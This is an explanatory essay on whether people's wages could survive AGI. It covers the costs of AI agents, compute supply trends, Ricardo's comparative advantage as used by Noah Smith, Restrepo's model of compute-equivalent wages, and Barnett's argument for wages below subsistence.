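An agent's cost also depends heavily on its setup. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) had people and an agent called ARTEMIS look for ways to break into the same computer systems. Two versions of ARTEMIS found similar numbers of weaknesses, though one cost $18.21 an hour to run and the other $59. The agent and the people also differed in which flaws they could find. ARTEMIS, which works by typing commands, found a flaw in an old server that every human tester missed because modern browsers refused to load the server's page. Its reliance on typed commands hurt it on another machine. An employer who wants both kinds of flaw found therefore can't decide on hourly rates alone.

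AI can also be cheap for the first part of a job and expensive for the rest. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI agents, proposed measuring the "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people become more cost-effective than AI. It tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that making training 1 per cent faster costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. That is about 16 hours of work at $150 an hour, most of it spent on ideas that failed (The Decoder, *METR introduces a new metric*).

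METR then gave several AI models up to $10,000 per run. The best, Opus 4.8, gained about 1.5 per cent, which people would have achieved for around $3,750. The expenditure horizons were between $0 and $3,300, so AI was better value only for small improvements. But the tests covered one hard research problem, and the models started from an entry that people had already optimised heavily. The results are also probably outdated because, as The Decoder points out, newer models such as Fable 5 and Opus 5 have come out since the tests.

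The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, worries that AI might become able to do a job before it can do it cheaply. METR's best-known graphs show agents completing ever longer software tasks, up from a few seconds of human work to a few hours, but the graphs leave out what the agents cost. Ord's worry applies if c, the cost per hour of human work replaced, is rising too. A higher cost per task doesn't by itself show that c is rising, because an agent that goes from one-hour tasks at $1 to ten-hour tasks at $10 still costs $1 per hour replaced.

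Reports of enormous AI bills are also easy to misread, because a team can spend more on compute than on salaries and still pay less for each piece of work if it gets far more done. For example, Landymore (2026), in *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents*, quotes an Nvidia vice president, Bryan Catanzaro, who told Axios that for his team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees". Estrada (2026), in *McKinsey*, reports that savings on each token were not reaching companies' bottom lines, and that the consultancy's experts advise executives to track something other than cost per token. The wage ceiling likewise depends on the cost of a finished claim rather than the cost per token.

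### Prices are falling, but demand may be outrunning capacity

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level. A c of $2 would fall to 2 cents in about two years and one month at the slowest rate, and in eight months at the fastest. But these rates apply only to the computing. If $1 of the $2 pays for a person to check the work, c can't fall below $1 until the checking gets cheaper or stops.

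Employers who need the best models pay much more. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026), the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 cost $4 per million tokens written and GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much. At those prices, writing the 40,000 tokens assumed for a software feature costs 16 cents or $1.20, not counting the tokens the agent reads. Epoch AI guesses that about half of what customers pay for GPT models is gross margin. If so, competition could lower c substantially without technical progress, though a chip shortage would help keep the margin up.

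Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. In November, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity.

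Demand seems to be growing faster still. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the number of tokens people wanted was rising about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply them from a model of fixed size was rising 3.4-fold. It therefore expected the price of using large models to rise, and noted that Anthropic was already cutting users' quotas at peak hours. The demand estimate is rough, because nobody outside the companies knows how many of those tokens come from small, cheap models. Work that last year's models could do could keep getting cheaper while the newest models get more expensive. The first AGI would presumably be one of the newest models, so it might be scarce and expensive for a while. In that case, people doing the same work would still set the price, as they do in the claims example.

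The May estimates can also be used to roughly count the twins. Epoch AI calculated that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second with Kimi K2.6. The low figure is for agents working with very long documents. At 35 tokens a second per copy, the minimum speed Epoch AI assumes users will accept, the chips could run 14 million to 570 million copies of the model at once. About 3.5 billion people have jobs. If capacity kept growing 3.4-fold a year, there would be one copy per worker between mid-2027 and mid-2030, and a hundred per worker almost four years after that.

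Kimi K2.6 is not AGI, and a more capable model might need several times as much computing per copy. But a copy can work 168 hours a week, and it may do far more per hour than a person. Chip counts don't show how many copies it takes to replace one worker, so they aren't enough to forecast wages. They do suggest that a shortage of computing alone would protect pay for years rather than decades, if growth continues at roughly this rate. For bricklaying or nursing, the number of robots also matters, and extra chips don't increase it.

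## Does comparative advantage guarantee people decent pay?

Some economists accept that AI may one day do every task better than people, but still expect people to earn good money. Noah Smith, an economist who writes the blog Noahpinion, has made the best-known case for this view. He relies on comparative advantage, which Ricardo used two centuries ago to explain why countries trade.

### Ricardo's hats and shoes

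In a footnote, Ricardo imagined two men who can both make hats and shoes. One is 20 per cent better than the other at making hats and a third better at making shoes. Ricardo argued that both men would gain if the better one made only shoes and left the hats to the other.

Suppose the slower man can make 180 hats or 180 pairs of shoes in a year, and the faster man can make 216 hats or 240 pairs. They could each divide the year equally between hats and shoes. Or they could specialise, with the slower man making only hats and the faster man spending one month on hats and eleven on shoes, so that the total number of hats stays the same.

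| | Hats | Pairs of shoes |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal time on each** | | |
| Faster man | 108 | 120 |
| Slower man | 90 | 90 |
| Total | 198 | 210 |
| **Specialising** | | |
| Faster man | 18 | 220 |
| Slower man | 180 | 0 |
| Total | 198 | 220 |

The faster man gives up 1.11 pairs of shoes for every hat he makes, while the slower man gives up only one pair. The slower man therefore has a comparative advantage in hats, even though he is worse at making them. Specialising produces ten more pairs of shoes from the same work.

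A merchant who could hire either man to make hats will pay the slower man at most five-sixths of the faster man's wage, because the slower man makes five-sixths as many hats. If the slower man asked for less than three-quarters of the faster man's wage, he would be the cheaper shoemaker as well, and merchants would bid his pay back up. So he earns between 75 and 83 per cent of what the faster man earns.

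If the faster man became a thousand times more productive at both jobs, he would still give up 1.11 pairs of shoes for each hat he made, so the slower man should still make the hats. But the slower man's wage would now be at most one twelve-hundredth of the faster man's. Their relative pay depends on the productivity gap between them, even though the division of work depends on how each man's skill at one job compares with his skill at the other.

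The same holds for Ricardo's more famous example, about countries. In *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, England needs 100 workers for a year to make a quantity of cloth and 120 to make a quantity of wine, while Portugal needs only 90 and 80 for the same quantities. Eaton and Kortum (2012), in *Putting Ricardo to Work*, calculate that the English wage must be between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the Portuguese wage. If it were above nine-tenths, Portugal would make both goods more cheaply and nobody would hire English workers.

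### Smith's doctor

*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024) begins with a venture capitalist called Marc who types faster than his secretary. Marc employs the secretary anyway, because typing would take time away from his deals.

Smith then replaces Marc with an AI. Suppose one gigaflop of compute (a toy unit, since a phone has far more) lets AI give a one-hour medical appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth $200. The AI would get the job if the compute had no other use, but the same gigaflop could produce $2,000 of electrical engineering. Using it for the appointment would produce $1,000 less, so it makes sense to put the AI on engineering and let the human doctor see the patient.

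The argument depends on what Smith calls a producer-specific constraint, a limit that applies to AI but not to people. Marc's limit is that there is only one of him. Smith thinks AI's limit is compute, because the supply will always be finite and human brains and muscles don't use any. Energy isn't a producer-specific constraint because people need it too.

He concludes from this that it is "possible — perhaps even likely" that the vast majority of people will have well-paid jobs, many of them similar to the jobs of 2024. He adds that AI could make society so rich that people pay more for human work than they do now. If income per person reached $10 million a year, he writes, rich people would happily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

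### From $200 to $10

In Smith's example, the human doctor's appointment is worth $200 because AI always has a more valuable use. If compute becomes more plentiful, AI will do the $2,000 engineering jobs first, then less valuable ones. Once the best remaining engineering job is worth less than $1,000, it becomes more profitable to use some AI for appointments. Competition then lowers the price of an AI appointment to what the gigaflop it uses could earn elsewhere. A human appointment is a fifth as good, so patients will pay at most a fifth as much for it.

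The last column of the table assumes that an hour of human engineering is worth a hundredth of what a gigaflop produces.

| Value of a gigaflop's best other use | Most a human doctor can charge per hour | Most the same person can earn as an engineer |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $200 | $20 |
| $1,000 | $200 | $10 |
| $500 | $100 | $5 |
| $50 | $10 | $0.50 |

Medicine is the person's better option in every row. Comparative advantage holds throughout and the doctor always has patients, but the fee falls by 95 per cent from the first row to the last. If the gigaflop's best other use were worth $40, the doctor would earn $8 an hour, the poverty line assumed earlier. As in the insurance-claims example, the price of AI limits what the person can charge, and here that price is AI's opportunity cost.

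Barnett (2025) argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that comparative advantage means people gain from specialising and trading, but doesn't guarantee that their wages will buy enough food.

Supporters of comparative advantage often concede that it doesn't guarantee decent pay. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* (2026) defends the principle with the example of a master weaver who leaves the bobbins to an apprentice, then acknowledges that the principle "says nothing about how the benefits are distributed". About a billion people in Africa can't afford a healthy diet, although comparative advantage applies to them as much as to anyone.

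If the AI sector grew large enough to do some of every kind of work, its costs would fix all relative prices. This related objection matters less than it seems to. In Eaton and Kortum's version of Ricardo's example, if Portugal makes both cloth and wine, its costs set their relative price, and English workers get nine-tenths of the Portuguese wage, the most they could get. Similarly, the human doctor gets the full fifth of the price of an AI appointment once AI does both jobs, but that price keeps falling as AI expands.

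The human doctor may not even be able to charge the full value of the fifth of a gigaflop they save per appointment. *Five misunderstandings about AI's labor impacts*, which generally defends the principle, notes that a person's work has to be worth more than the cost of integrating them. We don't employ chimpanzees, because training and communicating with them would cost more than their work is worth. If AI needs a tenth of a gigaflop to brief the doctor and check the notes, the most the doctor can charge in the last row falls from $10 to $5. If it needs more than a fifth, AI does the appointment itself. Scarcer compute wouldn't help the doctor then, because it would make the briefing and checking more expensive too.

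*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar result with a model of firms that hire both people and AI. Comparative advantage sorts people into the firms where they are most useful, but for one type of worker, every firm offers less than the person could get outside these firms. In one simulation, as AI becomes more competent, people who are good at coordinating move into teams of AI workers and keep their jobs. People whose strength is production leave employment, and wages fall for both groups. In the model, a person can earn more than an AI that is far better in every domain of work, but only if the person coordinates better than the AI, an advantage that AGI as defined here would remove.

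### Does abundance make AI's time more valuable?

Smith argues that no amount of abundance can make comparative advantage irrelevant, though technologists often tell him that compute will become too cheap for it to matter. In his account, more AI makes society richer, people spend their new wealth on what AI produces, and the value of AI's best uses rises. He thinks AI's opportunity cost therefore goes up "without limit" as AI produces more.

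He is right that somebody always has to choose how to use a finite amount of AI. But the doctor's fee depends on the value of the last gigaflop, which can fall while the total value of AI rises. Suppose compute grows a hundredfold and the value of the last gigaflop falls from $2,000 to $50. For every gigaflop that used to earn $2,000, a hundred now earn $50 each, or $5,000 in total. AI's owners earn two and a half times as much as before, but the doctor's fee drops to $10.

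For the last gigaflop to remain worth $2,000, people would need to find a hundred times as many uses worth that much. This could happen for a while, and Epoch AI estimates that demand is currently outgrowing capacity. But some of that growth in demand probably comes from models becoming able to do new things. AGI could do everything that people can, so demand would have to grow mainly because people became richer or wanted new things.

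Richer customers don't solve the problem either. A patient who can afford $2,000 still has little reason to pay it if an AI doctor five times as good charges $50. Some patients might pay extra because the doctor is human, but then the doctor's income depends on that preference rather than on comparative advantage.

### What if someone can copy Marc?

Marc needs a secretary because there is only one Marc. Suppose he earns $1,000 an hour on deals and types twice as fast as his secretary, and copies of him become available for $40 an hour. The first copies all work on deals. As their number grows, the good deals run out, until the next copy is worth more as a typist. The secretary then competes with typists who cost $40 an hour and get twice as much done, so the secretary can charge at most $20 an hour. That limit falls to 20 cents if a copy costs 40 cents an hour.

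Making another copy of an AI is profitable as long as the copy earns more than it costs. AI's opportunity cost can therefore stay far above the cost of supplying more AI only if something limits the supply or demand keeps growing faster than supply.

Steve Newman, a software engineer, put this problem to Smith by email in March 2024 and published the exchange as *Conversation with Noah Smith* (Newman, 2024). He asked why anyone who wanted to maximise wealth would spend resources on keeping human workers alive when they could build more chip factories. Smith answered that his argument works only if something limits how much compute people can build. Newman then asked whether investment wouldn't remove such limits in the long run, and Smith replied, "I don't know; that depends on technological considerations."

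Smith's main evidence for a lasting limit is Rock's law, a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Newman pointed out that the world could still afford to build new factories, or could keep building the previous kind, and Smith agreed. Compute can also get cheaper even if Rock's law holds. If a new factory costs twice as much but its chips provide four times the computing power, each gigaflop costs half as much.

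Econlib suggests a physical limit instead. The gates in today's transistors are about 48 nanometres apart, and the smallest possible gate is about 0.34 nanometres wide, which leaves room for roughly a 140-fold improvement in density. But the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024. Transistors shrank far less than that over the same period, so most of the saving came from elsewhere, and more such savings may be possible. People can also make more chips, even if there is a limit to how much computing fits on each one.

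Ricardo knew that his example had a similar weakness. He wrote that English capitalists, and consumers in both countries, would be better off if England's capital and labour moved to Portugal and made both the wine and the cloth there. He thought this didn't happen because people disliked leaving home and didn't trust foreign governments with their money. Investors don't seem to have a similar reluctance to put money into data centres. Ricardo's English workers could at least have followed the capital to Portugal, but workers today have no equivalent move that would make them as productive as AI.

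### Have ordinary workers already survived this?

Optimists sometimes cite history as evidence that workers can prosper despite more capable competitors. Over the past three centuries, growing populations, cities and better transport exposed low-skilled workers to competition from many millions of people, some of them better at every job. Yet low-skilled workers' incomes rose a great deal. A brilliant engineer can't work on an assembly line and teach at a university at the same time, so the assembly-line job goes to someone else.

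This is good evidence that being worse at everything doesn't make a worker useless, but weaker evidence about pay. It takes about twenty years to raise an engineer, who then works perhaps 40 hours a week and has to earn enough to eat, so competition from other people can't hold wages below subsistence for long. Competition from AI could, if AI costs less than keeping a person alive. The gap in ability between AI and people may also be much larger than the gap between an engineer and an ordinary worker. An engineer might be twice as fast on an assembly line, but probably not a thousand times as fast.

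Human newcomers also spend their wages, partly on goods and services that low-skilled workers produce. The income from AI's work goes to its owners, who support wages if they spend it on human work. But comparative advantage gives them no reason to prefer human work when AI does it better for less.

### What would $10 buy?

A better argument for optimism is that a $10 fee might buy a lot. The slower of Ricardo's two men can still make 180 hats a year, however fast his rival becomes. He can always refuse to trade, so his rival's progress can't leave him with fewer hats and shoes than he could make alone.

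The doctor's hourly pay doubles if we measure it in the AI work it can buy. In the first row of the table, the fee is $200 and a gigaflop costs $2,000, so an hour's pay buys a tenth of a gigaflop. In the last row, the fee is $10 and a gigaflop costs $50, so it buys a fifth. If people bought nothing but the work of AI, and AI needed nothing but compute, the 95 per cent fall in the fee would be harmless.

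But people also need housing, food and energy, which take land and materials as well as work. Suppose the doctor used to spend half of each $200 on these things, whose prices haven't changed, and half on things that now cost a twentieth as much. The same purchases now cost $100 plus $5, or $105, so $10 buys less than a tenth of them. If AI's owners also bid up the price of land and energy, the doctor can afford even less.

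The hatter's protection has the same weakness, since he needs leather, felt and somewhere to work. Someone who owns a farm and a house can live on what they produce for themselves if wages fall, but most people can't. So comparative advantage protects people from being worse off through trade than they would be on their own, but someone without land or tools may have a very low standard of living on their own.

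### How tight would a limit on AI have to be?

When Smith reposted his essay in 2026, he wrote that he had said only that people might have plentiful, high-paying jobs, but most readers had taken him to mean that they definitely would. One reason they might, he says, is a limit on AI that doesn't apply to people, such as a shortage of compute or restrictions on the energy and land that data centres can use. He says that both amount to a limit on data centres, and that if there is such a limit, comparative advantage "will make sure humans still have good jobs".

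A limit on AI keeps people's pay decent only if it is tight enough. If compute stops growing when the last gigaflop is worth $50, AI is limited, but the human doctor earns only $10. To keep the doctor's fee at $200, the limit must be tight enough that the last gigaflop is never worth less than $1,000.

A fixed cap on data centres also protects pay less as AI becomes more efficient. Suppose the cap keeps the price of a gigaflop at $1,000, but better software lets each gigaflop handle ten appointments instead of one. An AI appointment then costs $100, and the human doctor can charge only $20. To protect pay, a government might have to keep tightening the cap.

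This would be expensive. If a gigaflop costs $1 to supply and would produce $1,000 of value, forbidding it costs society $999. Governments could instead let AI expand, tax its owners and give people the money, which might leave the doctor better off than a protected fee would. Smith and Newman agreed in their emails that sharing the wealth was an alternative to limiting AI. They also agreed that without either, or some natural limit, a potentially large part of the population would be impoverished. Smith added that this would happen only if AI could replace the full range of human skills.

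Smith addresses pay more directly in *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, written later in 2026. He asks how well people would be paid for the jobs comparative advantage leaves them, and says that if the pay isn't enough for a decent life, "it's still game over for humanity". He supports limits on data centres in the long run, mainly to stop AI from outbidding people for natural resources, but thinks banning them now would badly damage the American economy.

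His position is now closer to Russell's than the title of the original essay suggests. Both think people's wages could be too low to live on if AI can do everything and nothing limits it. They differ mainly on how likely such a limit is.

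## What would people earn if AI could do every task?

Smith's argument that wages will stay up depends on a lasting limit on AI. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo instead assumes that AI can do every job and that computing power grows forever. In his model, workers as a group still earn at least as much as before AGI, although their share of national income falls to zero. Restrepo is a Yale economist who studies automation and sits on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic.

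### Two premises and two kinds of work

Restrepo's first premise is that for every kind of work, some finite amount of compute can replace an hour of human labour. For physical work, "compute" also covers the energy and the machines that AI controls. The premise even covers therapy, because Restrepo thinks enough compute could make up for a missing human touch, for example with an AI therapist that knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired. Replacing a therapist might take an enormous amount of compute, so the premise doesn't imply that AI will do all the work it can do.

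The second premise is that compute is finite at any moment but grows without limit.

Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. Work is a bottleneck if, with a fixed amount of it, output can't grow forever or the value of one more hour of it rises without limit. His suggested examples are producing food and energy, advancing science and keeping order. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of it and its price doesn't rise without limit. His examples include hospitality, customer support, the courts and academic economics.

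He proves that AI eventually does at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. If one such task were left entirely to people, the rest of the economy would grow while the amount of that task being done stayed the same. An extra hour of it would become so valuable that moving compute to it from other work would be worthwhile.

### From hours of work to units of compute

Suppose 100 people each work for an hour, and each can either grow food or nurse. Output is the square root of the product of food hours and nursing hours, so the economy needs both. Without AI, 50 people do each task, output is 50, and everyone earns 0.5.

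Now suppose it takes 2 units of compute to replace an hour of food-growing and 8 to replace an hour of nursing. Once AI does some of both, a person saves 2 units by growing food or 8 by nursing, so everyone should nurse. The 100 nurses are then worth the same to the economy as 800 units of compute. If there are Q units of actual compute, the economy has Q + 800 units in effect. It does best by putting half into each task, which gives (Q + 800)/4 hours of food-growing and (Q + 800)/16 hours of nursing. Multiplying these and taking the square root gives

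output = (Q + 800) / 8.

People and compute used to multiply each other's output, but now they simply add up. Each unit of compute adds an eighth of a unit of output, and each nurse adds eight times as much, or 1. Restrepo shows that the same thing happens with any number of tasks and a wide range of production functions. Where people work alongside AI, the wage settles at

wage = A × CEU.

A is the output from one more unit of compute. CEU (compute-equivalent units) is the compute needed to replace an hour of the person's time on whichever of their tasks requires the most compute.

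| Units of compute | Output | Output from one more unit (A) | Pay per person | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 200 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 800 | 200 | 0.125 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 7,200 | 1,000 | 0.125 | 1.00 | 10% |
| 799,200 | 100,000 | 0.125 | 1.00 | 0.1% |

Up to 200 units, AI gradually takes over growing food and people move into nursing. Between 200 and 800 units, people do all the nursing, and pay doubles because the growing supply of food makes each hour of nursing more valuable. Beyond 800 units, AI does nursing too, and pay stays at 1. The labour share then falls toward zero because total pay stays at 100 while output keeps growing.

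Before AGI, output would halve if half the people stopped working. In the last row, it would fall by 0.05 per cent, which is what Restrepo means by his title.

The ceiling also applies to supplementary work. Suppose it would take 20 units of compute to replace an hour of making pottery by hand, and those units produce 2.5 elsewhere. If buyers value the last hour of pottery at 1.5, the compute is worth more elsewhere, so potters keep the work and earn 1.5. If the value rose above 2.5, AI would start making pots. Potters can keep their jobs forever, but only if they earn less than the compute needed to replace them would produce elsewhere.

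### Would cheaper compute push the wage down?

Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, applies the same pricing rule to dollar figures. An H100, a widely used AI chip, cost about $2 an hour to rent in 2024. Zhu assumes that one H100 running a frontier model can do an hour's worth of skilled office work every hour, so people who are as productive as the AI can charge at most $2 an hour for that work. Under other assumptions about rental prices and productivity, this ceiling ranges from $1 to $10 for frontier models. Where a small model is good enough, the ceiling is 10 cents for people as productive as the AI. The figures are illustrative, but most are below the $8 poverty line assumed earlier.

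These figures are not estimates of wages after AGI, because an H100 rented for $2 when AI could do only some kinds of work. If each chip could replace a professional in any job, companies would bid up its rent while such chips were scarce. The prices of the goods people buy would also change.

In the food and nursing example, pay depends only on the ratio between the amounts of compute the two tasks need. If both tasks needed a tenth as much compute, each unit would produce ten times as much, and pay would still be 1. But if replacing a nurse took 2 units, the same as replacing a food-grower, everyone would earn 0.5, as they did before AGI.

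Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, makes a similar point. People often ask why anyone would hire them if a robot could do their job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity, and he answers that a kilowatt-hour could then produce a lot of valuable goods, so its owner could charge a lot for it. Russell's argument from the twins leaves out this effect. An hour of work in an industry gets cheaper relative to everything else if AI transforms only that industry, but not if AI transforms every industry equally.

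### Why A stops falling

In the last section, the human doctor's fee fell because the value of the last gigaflop dropped from $2,000 to $50. In the table, A also falls, but only until AI does both tasks. After that, every 8 extra units of compute add two hours of food-growing and half an hour of nursing, which together always produce 1 more unit of output.

Economists call this property constant returns to scale, which means that doubling every input doubles output. In the bakery, the third baker added less than the first because all three shared one oven. Restrepo's economy has no fixed input like the oven, since more compute can provide more of whatever production needs. Trammell compares the arrival of robots to population growth. If the number of people and the amount of equipment both double, nobody's wage has to fall.

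A would keep falling if the economy needed something that didn't grow with compute, such as land or rare minerals. Suppose output rose only with the square root of people and compute combined, both measured in units of compute. A hundredfold increase in that total would cut the value of each unit, and therefore wages, to a tenth. Barnett's case for wages below subsistence depends on decreasing returns of this kind. Trammell thinks constant returns are a reasonable approximation because natural resources now receive a fairly small share of output, but only "as long as we're not too far from current margins". An economy with a million times more compute would be far from current margins, so the approximation might not hold there.

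People may also value additional output less as they get more of it. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, the official comments on Restrepo's chapter, note that his production function covers both making things and enjoying them, so this could matter even if factories can double their output forever. People already change what they buy as they get richer, for example by spending more on healthcare and entertainment, and that alone breaks the assumption.

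Pay could also rise forever. In an extension of Restrepo's model, AI does scientific research too, and better technology multiplies the output of people and compute alike. If compute grows by 10 per cent a year and new ideas get harder to find at a moderate rate (β = 2 in his notation), technology improves by 5 per cent a year and output grows by 15 per cent. His equations imply that wages in production grow by 5 per cent a year, even as the labour share shrinks towards zero. But research that made only compute more productive wouldn't raise wages in this way. In a survey of models of full automation, Trammell and Korinek conclude that wages may rise or fall, depending partly on the direction of technical change.

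### The no-AGI zone

Restrepo argues that total wages can't end up lower than they were before AGI. Suppose a small but representative group of workers moved into a zone where nobody used AGI. With constant returns to scale, they would produce as much per head as everyone did before AGI. If they earned less than that outside the zone, moving them into it would raise the economy's total output. But a competitive market already arranges production so that no such move can raise output, so they must earn at least that much outside.

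The argument applies to the group's total pay, so some people's pay can still fall. Suppose people can't switch jobs, so 50 of the 100 can only grow food and 50 can only nurse. Each person earned 0.5 before AGI. With plenty of compute, nurses earn 8 × 0.125, or 1, while food-growers earn 2 × 0.125, or 0.25. Total pay rises from 50 to 62.5, but the food-growers lose half their pay. The zone doesn't help them, because they would need nurses to join them, and nurses who earn 1 outside won't come for 0.5.

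The argument also depends on compute and human skill being the only scarce inputs. If production also requires land, the zone has to compete with AI for it. Restrepo replies that wages and income from land would still be higher in total than before, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". But someone who rents their home doesn't own any land. Restrepo also expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy.

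Economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discussed the chapter in the podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* They otherwise enjoyed it but were harsh about the zone. Fradkin called it "a ridiculous argument". Benzell compared it to the old idea that anyone can go into the forest and make a living from the wood, and pointed out that a powerful AI might take the wood first.

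### A smooth transition or a sudden fall

Pay can reach its final level in very different ways. In Restrepo's first scenario, AI can do a job long before there is enough compute to make automating it worthwhile. AI takes over each person's tasks in order, starting with those that need the least compute. A person's pay falls while AI is taking over one of their tasks, then recovers once they have moved to others. Total pay rises throughout, and no one's pay drops suddenly.

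In his second scenario, compute is plentiful but some algorithms are still missing. Suppose there are 80,000 units of compute and AI can grow food but can't yet nurse, so all 100 people work as nurses. Output is 2,000, and each person earns 10 because food is so abundant that an hour of nursing is very valuable. Then somebody writes a program that can nurse, using 8 units of compute an hour. Output rises to 10,100, and pay falls to 1.

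Everyone has lost 90 per cent of their pay but still earns twice the 0.5 they earned before AI, so Restrepo's guarantee holds. The guarantee has a serious weakness, because it compares wages after AGI with wages in an economy that uses no compute at all. Thompson and colleagues object that workers today already live with partial automation, and they think it is unclear whether moving from partial to full automation would benefit them. The nurses could earn 10 again by setting up a zone with the old technology, but they would have to bring their share of the 80,000 units of compute, which other people may own.

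*A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, *Fortune*'s report on the chapter (Lichtenberg, 2026), suggests that the present looks more like the second scenario. It cites the high pay of electricians and plumbers, whose work AI can't do, and says construction workers on data-centre projects earn about $81,800 a year, roughly 32 per cent more than those on other projects. But companies want these workers because data centres are scarce, which sounds more like the first scenario. Restrepo says the actual path could combine the two.

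*Organizing Intelligence*, which includes firms in its model, suggests another way change could be sudden. Employment changes gradually when AI replaces people one by one inside mixed firms, but it can change abruptly when firms staffed entirely by AI outcompete human ones. Whether they do depends on how well AI systems work together, which Restrepo doesn't model. In one example, six human coders each earn about six times what they would get if they stayed out of production, because nobody can make more coders. An AI's owner can't earn such a premium for long, because AI can be copied.

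### How much compute is a person worth?

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second. He puts the capacity of all the world's computers at about 10^21, or the equivalent of 1,000 to 100,000 brains. He writes that it could reach 10^54 in the long run.

In his model, the labour share can't exceed humans' share of all computation. With 3.5 billion workers, human computation comes to between 3.5 × 10^25 and 3.5 × 10^27 operations a second. Today's computers add so little that the limit is above 99.99 per cent. The actual labour share is much lower because some income in the real economy goes to the owners of buildings, machines and land. The limit would fall to 50 per cent once computers matched the combined computing capacity of the workers' brains, which would take between 35,000 and 3.5 million times today's computer capacity. If capacity grew 2.5-fold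 a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for newly added AI computing power, this would take 11 to 16 years. Another tenfold increase would lower the limit to about 9 per cent.

These dates are very rough. A job may need much less compute than a brain uses, and Zhu's assumption of one H100 per office worker amounts to about 10^15 operations a second. For physical work, someone also has to build the robots. (Readers who know the chapter from *Fortune* should note that Lichtenberg gives 10^18 as the power of all human brains combined. It is the upper estimate for one brain.)

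No economy confined to Earth will get close to 10^54, even though future chips will be more efficient. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so reaching 10^54 with chips like it would take more power than a million billion suns give off.

The labour share reaches zero only if compute grows forever, and there are reasons to doubt that it will. Thompson and colleagues report that yearly gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52 per cent in 1994–2003 to 4 per cent in 2015–2018. AI computing power has kept growing fast since then, but partly because companies spend far more on it. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* adds that investors must always find it worthwhile to build more, however much capital already exists. Fast progress makes that condition harder to meet because it makes last year's AI obsolete.

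The wage result depends less on compute growing without limit. In the food and nursing example, pay reaches its final level at 800 units of compute. If compute stopped growing at 7,200 units, people would still earn 1 each, and the labour share would stay at 10 per cent.

### What could go wrong within a century?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues, against the title of Restrepo's chapter, that people will be missed. In its model, a growing amount of AI work goes unchecked, and some of it only looks useful while eroding the economy's capital. People are therefore still needed to verify AI's work, decide what it should aim for and accept liability when it fails. This is mainly an objection to the first premise. If AI can also check work reliably, checking is one more task with a compute cost. Otherwise, AI can't yet do every task, and compute alone won't keep the economy growing.

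Benzell and Fradkin tried to turn the results into forecasts for the first hundred years after AGI. Benzell thought there was a more than 90 per cent chance that the labour share would fall from about 60 per cent to between 5 and 20 per cent, but less than a 10 per cent chance that it would fall below 1 per cent. AI might automate 90 per cent of jobs, then 95, then 97, and workers in the last essential jobs could still earn a large part of income a century later. Fradkin doubted that a result about infinity was much use for predicting any particular century.

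Before discussing the model, Benzell gave a 70 per cent chance that average real wages would be higher a century after AGI than today. Fradkin said "more like 80%", though the episode's notes list him as agnostic. Reading the chapter moved Benzell's estimate by only one percentage point. He was mainly worried about things the model leaves out: AI might use up resources that people need for their work, and investors might stop paying for the tools and training that make people productive.

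## Could AI outbid people for capital, land and energy?

Restrepo's proof that total wages can't fall treats compute and human skill as the only scarce inputs. But a baker also needs an oven, a building and power, as well as food and somewhere to live. If AI competes for the same things, pay could fall even though AI makes the economy far more productive.

In a January 2025 article for Epoch AI, Barnett puts the chance that wages will fall below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. The AGI he has in mind can also do physical work. He calls these odds guesses, and he didn't derive them from a model. The 100-year figure is hard to reconcile with the view of Benzell and Fradkin, who thought it 70 to 80 per cent likely that average wages would be higher a century after AGI. Barnett's forecast covers only wages, and he is broadly optimistic about people's lives because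 investments, welfare and charity could support them.

### More bakers, same ovens

Barnett treats AGI as a huge increase in the number of workers. Suppose that

output = K^0.35 × L^0.65,

where K is capital, such as ovens and buildings, and L is effective labour, which means people plus any AI that can replace them. Workers receive 65 per cent of output, slightly more than in the earlier example with the twins. The wage is 0.65 × (K/L)^0.35, so it depends only on the amount of capital per worker.

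If capital stays fixed, ten times as much effective labour cuts the wage to 45 per cent of its old level, a hundred times as much cuts it to 20 per cent, and a thousand times as much cuts it to 9 per cent. If capital grows as fast as labour, the wage doesn't change.

Capital might well lag behind AI labour for a while. Barnett points out that the world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would take a huge planning and permitting effort. But he warns that this version of his argument is potentially misleading, because AGI could help build factories and invent better ones.

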